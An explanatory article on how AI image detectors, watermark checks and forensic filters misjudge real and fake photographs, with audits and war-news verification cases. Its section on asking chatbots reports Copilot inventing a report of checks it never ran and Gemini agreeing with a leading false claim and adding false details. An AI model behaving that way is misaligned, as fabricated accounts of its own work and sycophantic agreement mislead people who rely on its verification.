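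Two weeks later, on 21 October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said the images were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

This could happen in at least three ways. The detector may have found a mark that wasn't there. Somebody may have edited the pictures with an AI tool without the politician knowing, since people often post pictures that someone else took or edited. Or a denial may have been untrue. Google's decision to update the detector suggests that the detector was at least partly at fault, but the five denials alone would not establish that.

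Berg (2026), a German photojournalist, had made a similar complaint in February. His *Novel Vulnerability Report*, submitted to Google's program for reporting AI flaws, describes a photograph that he took and edited by hand in Adobe Lightroom. He writes that Gemini reported a SynthID mark and attributed most or all of the picture to Google's AI. The file carried signed provenance metadata listing his manual edits. Google rejected the submission.

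Berg thinks the detector mistook the sharp edges that his editing left around the subject for signs of AI. That explanation came out of his chat with Gemini, and it fits a classifier that looks for visual traces better than a watermark reader, which tests for one particular pattern. His account alone can't show whether the mark was present, the watermark reader made a mistake or the chatbot misreported the result. But like a student with a Turnitin flag, a photographer in his position has to rely on the company that runs the check, because the key is secret and he can't examine the mark himself.

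### A million checks a day

Google reports more than one million SynthID checks a day in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, not counting the new public site. At that scale, even a small error rate can affect many people. If the detector wrongly found a watermark in 1 of every 10,000 unmarked files, one million checks would produce up to 100 false alarms a day. At the 1% false-alarm rate that OpenAI used in its text tests, there would be up to 10,000 a day. At 1 in 2 million, there would be about one every two days.

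If a tenth of the checked files carried a mark and the watermark reader found nearly all of them, there would be about 100,000 correct hits a day and 90 false ones. With 99.9% of hits correct, people would be right to take a hit seriously. Over a year, however, the false hits would add up to about 33,000, and each could cost a photographer a sale or discredit a real picture.

These averages assume that people check different files, but they often check the same one. People might check a genuine photograph from an attack 5,000 times in an afternoon. If the watermark reader misreads that file and treats every copy alike, all 5,000 checks give the same wrong answer. People may then cite each other's results as confirmation, although they have only repeated a single test.

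The same arithmetic applies to Full Fact's five pictures. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the charity would expect five false hits only after checking about 50,000 unmarked pictures. If it checked a few hundred and all five pictures were free of AI, the rate for pictures like these must have been far higher, perhaps because they had gone through the same kind of editing or compression. If people sent the pictures to Full Fact because the detector had already flagged them, the five cases are weak evidence of the rate.

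## Why do image detectors call real photographs fake?

Many AI pictures carry no watermark that a public checker can find, so people also use classifiers and forensic filters, which look for traces of AI or editing in the picture itself. These tools sometimes flag genuine photographs. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (2026) that 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.3%) were wrong. ScamAI flagged six of the photographs, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none.

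Fifteen photographs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. ScamAI's true error rate on such pictures could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, and the two tools that made no errors could still have rates as high as 18%.

### What an image classifier learns

An image classifier, like a text classifier, learns from labeled examples. Nobody tells the model what to look for, so it can use any pattern that differs between the real photographs and the AI pictures in those examples.

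Some of the patterns a detector learns come from the generator. Many generators build a small internal version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves faint regularities among neighboring pixels. A camera sensor instead adds a little random noise to every pixel. Other patterns come from how the training pictures were collected. If the real photographs were large files straight from cameras and the AI pictures were small files from the web, the detector could score well by treating small, heavily compressed pictures as AI. It would then flag a real photograph that a messaging app had shrunk.

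Ordinary processing also damages the fine detail that classifiers rely on. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers. One gives the average brightness, and the others measure patterns from coarse to fine. To save space, the software rounds each number to a multiple of a set step, with larger steps at lower quality. Most of the numbers for fine detail become zero, which removes much of the sensor noise.

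Resizing replaces pixels with blends of their neighbors, which removes noise and can create regular patterns like those in generated images. A screenshot often leaves a photograph both resized and compressed, because it copies the picture at screen size and the next app compresses the copy. Phones merge several exposures, remove noise, sharpen edges and may blur the background before the owner sees the photograph.

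ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false flags, and that news photographs from war zones often have several of these qualities. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, blamed low resolution. Blur may explain why Hive, which made no mistakes on the 15 photographs, rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister 96.9% likely to be AI-made. These explanations are plausible, but the audit did not test them, for example by compressing the same photograph in stages and comparing the scores.

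### Error level analysis, step by step

Error level analysis, one of the best-known forensic filters, uses the rounding in JPEG files:

1. The software saves a copy of the picture at a known JPEG quality.
2. It subtracts the copy from the picture, pixel by pixel.
3. It brightens the differences, which are usually too faint to see, and displays them as a map.

The method can expose a pasted object because the object has a different saving history from its surroundings. Suppose a camera saved a photograph with a step of 10, so every number in the file is a multiple of 10. (Real files use different steps for coarse and fine patterns.) Someone pastes in an object whose numbers include 36 and 24, then saves the result with a step of 2, which changes none of the numbers. The analysis then saves a copy with a step of 10. The background doesn't change, but 36 becomes 40 and 24 becomes 20, so the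 object appears as a bright patch on a dark map.

An untouched photograph can produce a bright patch too. The software usually saves its copy at one fixed quality, whatever the camera used. Suppose that quality rounds the photograph's stored numbers to multiples of 6. In a clear sky almost all the numbers are 0, and they stay 0. A sharp roofline needs many large numbers, and these shift, with 40 becoming 42 and 20 becoming 18, so the roofline looks bright although nobody has edited it.

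Saving a picture again can cause a false alarm or hide a forgery. If a news site resizes the untouched photograph, its numbers no longer fall on multiples of 10, and detailed areas can look bright across the map. If a social network saves the forged picture with a step of 10, the pasted object's numbers also become multiples of 10, and the bright patch disappears.

A careful reader therefore compares edges with edges and smooth areas with smooth areas. One bright roofline among many means little. A bright patch in the middle of an even wall deserves a closer look, though a legitimate retouch could cause it.

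A picture that AI generated in one piece may have no odd patch. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) shows an AI-generated face whose map was almost featureless, which could be mistaken for a sign that the picture was real.

### Six public tools in the hands of investigators

Two professional investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests for that study. They put 100 images (63 fake, 37 real) through three forensic platforms, each with several filters, and used the combined output to decide whether each image was fake. One investigator then judged a different set of 150 images (90 fake, 60 real) by eye, using only zoom, before the two ran that set through three classifiers.

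The last column of the table gives each tool's likelihood ratio.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically (filters) | 83% | 30% | 2.8 |
| FotoForensics (filters) | 84% | 43% | 1.9 |
| InVID & WeVerify (filters) | 87% | 62% | 1.4 |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 70% | 8% | 8 |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 52% | 8% | 6 |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 48% | 7% | 7 |
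| One investigator, by eye | 94% | 7% | 14 |

False alarms on the forensic platforms depend partly on who reads the maps, and another analyst might do better or worse. Even so, an experienced investigator using InVID & WeVerify, a browser plug-in for checking pictures, wrongly judged 23 of 37 real images to be fake. The investigator classified 69 of the 100 images correctly, compared with the 63 they would have got right by calling every image fake.

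About half of the real images in this set had harmless edits such as cropping, resizing or brightness changes. Rettinger and colleagues included them because almost every photograph is processed in some way, and they attribute many of the false alarms to compression and resizing.

InVID & WeVerify's documentation warns that a single filter may highlight parts of a genuine picture, and recommends looking for agreement among several. But in one genuine photograph, error level analysis and four compression filters all highlighted overlapping areas because a brightly colored object stood out against its background. They were all responding to the same contrast, so their agreement was closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Another filter, which searches for copied regions, found far too many in a picture of a building with repeating architectural details.

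The classifiers rarely labeled a real image fake, but they missed many fakes. All three missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. DecopyAI detected every face generated by StyleGAN3 but only one in ten generated by StarGAN2. A low overall detection rate can therefore combine near-perfect results on familiar generators with total failure on others.

The fakes also tended to be smaller. The longest side was 500 pixels or less in 54 of the 90 fakes but in only 12 of the 60 real images. Flagging every image of that size as fake would have been right 68% of the time, the same as Bitmind and slightly better than DecopyAI. There is no sign that the three classifiers follow such a rule, since they caught only 44% to 52% of the small fakes. But a classifier trained on a similar collection could learn this rule, and would then label small real photographs as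 fake.

The poor results on small fakes also complicate the companies' explanation for false alarms. Lost detail removes evidence, which can push a verdict toward either real or AI, depending on the classifier's training. Different generators also produce images of different sizes, so the misses may be due to the generator rather than the size.

The scores were little help in spotting mistakes. DecopyAI's average score was 94% for the four real images it wrongly flagged and 88% for the fakes it caught. Its average for the HeyGen fakes was 0.05%. Trusting only extreme scores would not have filtered out these errors.

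The investigator's 94% accuracy is the best result in the table, but it comes from one trained person who averaged 43 seconds per image. Many of the fakes came from older generators that make visible mistakes in eyes, teeth and small objects, so the same person might do worse on pictures from 2026. The investigator can be compared only with the classifiers, because nobody judged the filters' 100 images by eye alone. In a later conference version, Rettinger and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a higher "accuracy point estimate" than any classifier's.

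Combining the investigator with a classifier worked well on this set. When they agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83% to 89% of cases, usually because the classifier had labeled a fake as real.

### Fewer false accusations, more missed fakes

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports a broader test from early 2026, with more than 1,000 scans by over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools were better at recognizing real images than fakes. Many identified a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing as fake, although ChatGPT did not. They had more trouble with an invented scene of a seaside port, possibly because some makers train their detectors mostly on faces for fraud checks. Most tools also missed AI edits to real photographs, including the White House's doctored picture of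 Nekima Levy Armstrong.

The article gives no error rates, but NewsGuard's figures support the same conclusion. Blachez and colleagues also used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each of their 15 photographs. For one, they asked the chatbot to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. For the other, they asked it to change the photograph's meaning, such as by adding a missile strike or swapping the flags. They counted an image as flagged if a detector gave it a score of 50% or more.

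| Tool | Real photographs flagged | Lightly retouched versions flagged | Seriously altered versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because Blachez and colleagues write that it flagged nine of the 15 altered images, which is 60%, but also give its detection rate as 73.33%, which would be 11 images. With either figure, the five tools together correctly classified 87% of the real photographs and roughly 75% of the seriously altered ones.

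Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the real photographs as fake, but they missed more of the altered ones than the other detectors did. Raising a single detector's threshold for calling a picture fake reduces false alarms but misses more alterations, though one detector can still do better than another on both measures. AI or Not flagged only one real photograph and caught every serious alteration, so it did better on both than ScamAI and ZeroGPT on these pictures.

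The trade-off affects how reliable each tool's flags and clean results are. ScamAI flagged altered pictures only twice as often as real ones, so its flag doubles the odds of a serious alteration. If one in ten of the war pictures that people check has been seriously altered and the rest are untouched, about 18% of ScamAI's flags would be right, compared with 63% of AI or Not's. Sightengine instead passed two-thirds of the altered pictures, so a clean result would lower a 50% suspicion of alteration only to 40%.

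Checking with several tools would have left many people more confused, because at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. At least six of the 15 real photographs were flagged by one or more tools, so someone who wanted to discredit one of those pictures could have used a screenshot of the result.

### When does a photograph become AI-generated?

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as fake. Chatbots often redraw a whole picture when a user asks for a change, so improving the lighting can leave the same traces as adding a missile. Ng told NewsGuard that ScamAI's model will classify a real photograph as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its basic model targets fully generated or heavily edited pictures, and that the company has other models for lighter edits.

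Whether retouched pictures count as real can change a detector's measured error rate more than improving the detector would. If the 15 retouched pictures count as real, ScamAI wrongly flagged 20 of 30 real pictures and Sightengine flagged 4. If they count as AI-made, ScamAI caught 26 of 30 AI-made pictures and Sightengine caught 9. A photo competition that bans AI editing might reasonably prefer ScamAI's definition. Someone checking whether a missile hit a ship needs a different one, because retouching the lighting doesn't change whether it hit.

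Cameras and editing software make the line between real and fake photographs harder to draw each year, and Instagram's labels show the difficulty of marking it with one phrase. In May 2024 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, began adding "Made with AI" to posts, and photographers soon found the label on their own work. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a picture of Istanbul's Galata Tower that was labeled because the photographer had removed a speck of dust in Photoshop. Slashdot's *Meta Is Tagging Real Photos As 'Made With AI,' Says Photographers* reports that a photograph of a cricket team celebrating a title was labeled too.

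Meta said it relied on signals shared across the industry and on users' own disclosures. PetaPixel edited a picture with Photoshop's Generative Fill, an AI tool, then copied it into a new document and saved it. Instagram did not label the copy, which suggests that the system was reading information stored in the file instead of judging the picture. In a case like the dust speck, the signal could be accurate, since someone had used an AI tool, while the label "Made with AI" misled viewers about the photograph. Anyone who wanted to deceive could remove the signal in seconds, so the label was likely to be applied to the pictures of people who had nothing to hide.

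In a case study summarized in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledges that the labels on minor edits surprised many creators. It changed the wording to "AI info", which covers anything made or edited with AI tools. The new label is less likely to be wrong, but it tells viewers much less. In September 2024, Meta moved the notice for edited pictures into a menu, its second update in three months according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

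The problem returned in 2026. *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, describes Instagram putting an "AI Content" label on photographs after users removed the background in the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures appeared without a label. The cause is unclear, since Meta's system may read file information, analyze the pixels or do both.

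Missing labels are common on other platforms too. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only 169 of them, about a third. Some have since improved. In Indicator's March 2026 update, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. Reuters found that Meta's detector missed more than half of the images from the company's own generator, Muse Image, once they were cropped (Sarwar, 2026, *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*).

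On 2 December 2026 Meta announced a rule that comes closer to what viewers want to know. Creators must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, but minimally edited pictures need no label (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Meta will limit the reach of posts that break the rule and stop recommending accounts that break it repeatedly. Somebody still has to decide how much editing counts as minimal, and NewsGuard's five tools differed widely on that.

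Mistakes now have more serious consequences as well. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. To make a wrongly flagged post eligible for recommendations again, a photographer must either ask for a review or declare that AI made the picture.

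## Do detectors help or hinder the checking of breaking news?

When a detector wrongly labels a real war photograph as AI-generated, it can give people a reason to believe that an attack never happened. Reporters and human rights groups check pictures from wars and disasters through open-source investigation, which means establishing facts from publicly available material such as posts, maps and satellite images. That work can take days, while a detector gives a result in seconds. But a detector only assesses whether a picture was made or altered with AI, and a picture made without AI can still come from a different war than the one it is said to show.

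### How investigators check a picture

Investigators usually start by looking for the earliest copy of a picture. A reverse image search compares the picture's colors, shapes and textures with those in a database and lists the matches. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) recommends this as the best way to verify a picture, since the earliest copy often leads to the person who took it. Investigators then compare buildings and terrain with maps to find the place, use shadows, weather records and street signs to work out the time, and look for someone else's footage of the same scene.

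Sometimes one reverse image search is enough to check a photograph. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly identified a photograph from Gaza as showing a Yazidi girl in Iraq, and many users repeated the claim. The German broadcaster DW ran a reverse image search and traced the picture to the Associated Press, whose photographer Abdel Kareem Hana had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. It was one of 11 from a community kitchen, and the agency had also published a picture of the girl from another angle.

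| Step | What the investigator does | What a detector's result adds |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy | Searches for older and sharper versions | Nothing directly, though a detector is more reliable on an early copy than on a screenshot |
| Source | Finds who took the picture and asks for the original file | A watermark can tie the file to an AI tool, but not to a person |
| Place | Compares the scene with maps and satellite images | Nothing about the location, but it may expose an invented event in a real place |
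| Time | Checks shadows, weather and later changes to the site | Nothing, since a genuine picture from the wrong year should pass |
| Other footage | Looks for the same scene from another position | A flag is a reason to look harder, but a matching picture by someone else is usually stronger evidence |

Detectors could become more useful for the third step. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, by staff of WITNESS, a human rights organization that specializes in video, warns that matching a video to a real place no longer shows that the video is genuine. Israel did strike Evin Prison in Tehran in 2025, but major newsrooms accepted a convincing fake video of the strike.

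The article also describes a video whose authenticity remains unsettled. On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media released what appeared to be security camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Investigators matched the buildings and worked out the coordinates of two explosions, and fact-checkers declared the video genuine. But experts who used AI detectors noticed local blurring and thought the blast moved people and motorcycles unnaturally. Other sources documented the strike, so only the footage was in doubt.

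### Satellite pictures of Ukraine, 2015

A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. Four days later Russia's defense ministry presented satellite pictures that seemed to place Ukrainian Buk missile launchers within range of the aircraft. Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defence* (2015) used two methods to argue that the pictures were false.

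The first method was to compare the Russian pictures with dated pictures on Google Earth. *Fake MH17 satellite pics* (Dillon, 2015) gives the example of a farmer's field, where rows are visible on 2 July and 21 July but not in May. The Russian picture apparently doesn't show the rows, though it should if a satellite took it in mid-July. Bellingcat, an investigative group, dated the Russian pictures to June. The second method was error level analysis, the forensic filter that looks for areas with a different saving history. Bellingcat concluded from it that someone had removed a launcher from one picture and added launchers to another.

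The Moscow Times (2015) quoted the report's claim that its forensic analysis proved the case "clearly and unequivocally", and Britain's delegation to NATO recommended the report on Twitter. Critics objected to the filter, error level analysis. The German image analyst Jens Kriese told *Der Spiegel* that it was subjective and that Bellingcat was reading tea leaves. His criticism was reasonable, but it didn't affect the evidence from the rows in the field, which anyone could check on Google Earth.

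A year later, Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) ran two of the Russian slides through Tungstène, a professional forensic program. In one slide, several filters picked out the same three regions that Bellingcat had found, and the researchers judged one cloud almost certainly altered or added. In the other, the noise in the launchers was more like the noise in the added labels than in the surrounding field. The researchers concluded that the slides were worthless as evidence, but allowed that someone might only have sharpened the launchers. They had only low-quality copies and asked Russia to release the originals.

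*‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016) quotes Neal Krawetz, founder of the FotoForensics tool that Bellingcat had used, calling an analysis covered by The New York Times "outright fraud". The date suggests that Krawetz meant the Tungstène analysis. Another check used geometry rather than filters. A reader's comment under the post by Dill and colleagues quotes the satellite analyst Marco Langbroek, who found that the launchers' viewing angle did not appear to fit the satellite's position.

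### A photograph from Israel, 2023

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government's Twitter account posted a photograph of what it described as a baby's burnt body. The commentator Ben Shapiro shared it one morning. That afternoon Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot showing that the free detector AI or Not had labeled it AI-generated. 404 Media ran the photograph through the detector and got the same result, so the screenshot was accurate even though the detector was probably wrong.

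According to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023), one post with a screenshot of a detector's result drew more than 21 million views before it came down. The company behind the detector later changed the result to "inconclusive", explaining that someone had compressed the picture and altered it to hide identifying details.

Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the picture for 404 Media. Image generators of the time struggled with straight lines and regular shapes, but a table leg and a screw in the picture looked right. The shadows were all consistent with a light from above. His own classifiers and four other detectors also rated the picture real. His analysis answered the question of whether AI had made the picture, but Farid could not tell what it showed or when it was taken, so the question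 about the baby remained open.

He put the accuracy of the best automated tools at 90%. If that means a tool flags 90% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by 9. Researchers were finding few AI fakes in that war, and Poynter reports that most debunked footage was real but came from other places or earlier conflicts. If 5% of the pictures people checked were AI-made, only about a third of the tool's flags would be right.

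### Graves in Minab, 2026

Iranian authorities said 168 people died in an attack on a school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran. On 3 March the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of graves that he said were for more than 160 girls killed there. People sharing pictures of the burial site soon received false corrections. One X user told a journalist that a picture showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic.

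The Indian fact-checker Alt News used a reverse image search to trace a photograph of the attack site to Araghchi's post. The post gave investigators a date and a named source, although Araghchi, as foreign minister, has an interest in how people see an attack on his country. Full Fact reports that satellite images show several strikes and burn marks around a school in Minab, and that independent media could not verify the details.

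An AI detector would not have resolved this dispute, because the photograph was real and the false claim was that it came from another country. A detector could have helped with a different picture, which Full Fact debunked. It was a fake scene of people leaning over body bags, and a British member of parliament was among those who shared it as a picture of the children's funeral. Viewers had good reason to suspect some pictures of Minab, but a fake picture did not mean that the attack was invented.

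### A prime minister in a café, 2026

Rumors that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were already spreading when he gave a televised briefing on 12 March 2026. People shared a blurry frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but Grok told users that the hand showed "a classic AI artifact". According to Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026), one post about the fingers drew nearly five million views, and the researchers' explanation was largely drowned out.

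On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee and holding up both hands. Users shared a result from the detector Hive, which rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* shows another post from that day giving a score of 78.9%. Grok also labelled the video a deepfake.

Even at face value, a score of 96.9% would not have proved that the video was AI-generated. If Hive had calibrated its score on equal numbers of real and AI videos, that score would be about 31 times as likely for an AI video as for a real one. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance that the prime minister's account would post a fabricated video should then have raised that estimate to about 24%. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, made a similar point to Chowdhury, saying that calling an official government video AI-generated requires far more proof than saying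 the same of a random TikTok clip.

Other evidence showed that the video was real. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) matched beams and shelves in the video to a recording of the café from September 2025. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit. Skeptics claimed that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but two Northwestern University researchers found a date in 2026.

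Detection experts were more divided. GetReal Security, a company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI, while the Northwestern researchers got mixed results on Netanyahu's videos. WITNESS passed the café video to three independent teams, which used lip-sync, face-swap and motion detectors, among others. None of the teams found significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged the area around the cup, which the experts attributed to its contrast with Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode had blurred the background. Blachez and colleagues instead suspected a filter or light edit, which they think prompted Hive's result.

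The rumor continued anyway. When Netanyahu posted an outdoor video on 16 March, users noticed a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger, and a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, called the footage fake. Between 9 and 17 March the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms, though that count would include people denying it.

### Why a screenshot persuades

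In 2023, and again with the café video, people posted screenshots of the detector's verdict, so others could see it without visiting the detector. AI or Not's website warned that it could give inaccurate results, but a screenshot can leave such warnings out. The company also could not correct the copies that people had already shared.

A detector gives a result faster than checking shadows or finding a second photograph, and Hinkle's screenshot appeared within hours of Shapiro's post. A detector also looks impartial. Someone who distrusts the Israeli government can dismiss its statements and those of friendly journalists, but a percentage from a company with no part in the war is harder to dismiss. Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that machine verification feels more objective than human judgment and so creates false confidence.

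Something that only resembles a detector's output can be used to cast doubt on a photograph. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike in Tehran on 1 March 2026. An X user posted colored "heatmaps" of them as proof of AI. Two specialists found the heatmaps unlike real forensic output, and one thought that AI had made the heatmaps. Kouchari posted his unedited versions but later deleted them. Another photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds after Kouchari from a different position.

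Eight days after the strike, an account with a scientific-sounding name used error level analysis to claim that a New York Times photograph of a Tehran crowd was fabricated. Its thread drew more than 600,000 views. The account had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the resulting map reflected how Instagram and the phone had processed the picture. Bellingcat's use of the same method in 2015 was also open to criticism, but the Google Earth comparison supported its conclusion.

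It is hard to tell how many people changed their minds because of these results. View counts include people who laughed or disagreed, and researchers and reporters wrote about these cases because they went wrong. The rumor that Netanyahu had died was popular days before anyone posted Hive's score, so the score probably strengthened existing beliefs more often than it created new ones.

### The liar's dividend

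The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who called a video of his controversial promises a deepfake. The event had a large crowd, several camera angles and a sign language interpreter, which would have been almost impossible to fake at the time.

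Such denials can increase support for a politician. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, describes five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals with invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a report misinformation raised support more than staying silent or apologizing did. It worked against written reports but had little effect against video, and it did not reduce general trust in the media.

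These experiments offer little evidence about denials backed by a detector's score, because the politicians in them made the claim without one. What people say in a survey about an invented response may also differ from what they believe after a week of rumors about a war. The video result may be out of date, since the paper appeared before video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 made realistic fakes easy to produce. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report that doubt about authentic footage is rising sharply, but they base this on the cases that reach WITNESS.

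### What specialists found in 2025

Those cases come through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS set up in 2023 to connect journalists and human rights groups with forensic experts. Even these experts often got unclear results. A video supposedly showing the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks was too low in resolution for their detectors to be conclusive. Detectors gave contradictory results on a picture of a wounded Ukrainian soldier, so the analysts had to look at the accounts that shared it and search for images in a similar style.

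People had often re-recorded the footage before anyone analyzed it. The Borhan Street video, for example, was a recording of a monitor playing security footage. Each new copy removes file information and damages the traces that detectors use. An open-source writer for The Atlas News (2023) showed the effect with a satellite picture of the ruined theater in Mariupol. A free detector classified the picture as human-made. It became less confident when he photographed the picture on his computer screen, and after he added blur and noise, its result was about evenly split between human-made and AI-generated. He tested only one picture with an early detector, but he changed only the image quality, not the scene.

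The experts also said that gaps in training data limited the detectors' accuracy on recordings in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects. The experts sometimes did not speak the language, so they could not notice when a result was wrong. A native Spanish-speaking linguist identified rhythms and grammar that helped to confirm that an alleged recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was authentic. Detectors also struggled with walkie-talkie audio from Sudan because they had not been trained on that kind of sound.

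In a Georgian court case against protesters, a detector wrongly labeled a video as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around an important detail. The experts recognized this as ordinary editing and explained it.

These cases are a poor guide to average accuracy, because journalists send WITNESS the files they could not verify themselves, and neither article reports how often the experts disagreed or were wrong. Still, newsrooms are most likely to want help with files like these, which differ greatly from the clean pictures in many benchmarks.

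### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people skip specialist tools and ask a chatbot. In June 2025 hundreds of X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, which drew almost 7 million views. Michigan Public (2025) reports that its answers sometimes changed within minutes from "likely shows real damage" to "likely not authentic". AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* reports that the Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed more than 100,000 X posts and found that Grok struggled to check facts during the same conflict.

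The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, ran a more systematic test, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes. Its researchers gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real and who took it, where and when. Only 14 of the 280 answers identified the location, date and photographer correctly. Every chatbot called at least one real photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

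The errors came partly from how the chatbots searched. Most described the picture in words and searched for those words, instead of comparing images as reverse image search does. One mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fitted both. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of Gaza AI-generated because it had not found the picture in news outlets, but a failed search doesn't show that a picture was never published. Copilot made up an entire report of checks it had not done.

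All ten photographs were genuine, so the test could not show how often chatbots accept fakes. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), reporting for the news agency AFP in *AI's blind spot*, found examples of chatbots doing so. Google's AI mode told users that a picture of Elizaldy Co, a Philippine politician under investigation for corruption, was authentic. AFP traced the picture's creator, who had made it with Google's own image generator. Gemini and Copilot also accepted a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir.

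Both reports concern models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, as they do on text. Leading questions can still produce wrong answers. In an example from the Reuters Institute article, WITNESS staff asked Gemini about a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, and it identified the scene correctly. When they added that they had read the photograph came from the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and supplied false details to match.

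Chatbots can be useful for finding clues that a person then checks. Most chatbots in the Tow Center test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. In a Bellingcat investigation, three ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where pictures came from. That is especially helpful for a new picture from an unknown account, when a reverse image search has nothing to match.

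### Where detectors exposed fakes

An invented picture often has no earlier copy, photographer or second angle, so a reverse image search that finds nothing cannot distinguish it from a genuine picture posted a minute ago. A detected watermark can show that the picture is AI-generated, at least for files from participating tools. The hospital picture of Mitch McConnell was one example. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* describes another, which people shared thousands of times as a tribute to the dead of Minab. The picture carried a SynthID mark from OpenAI's tools. Full Fact also checked photographs of the team's five matches that year and found that neither the kit nor the scene matched. Real players had held up school bags in March, which made the story behind the fake plausible.

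Classifiers have helped too. Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, reports that detection tools identified as AI-generated a picture that spread after protests in France on 17 October. In Mexico, free detectors gave conflicting results for a photograph that seemed to show the president with the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. More advanced tools gave a clear result with high confidence, according to anlen, but few journalists have access to them.

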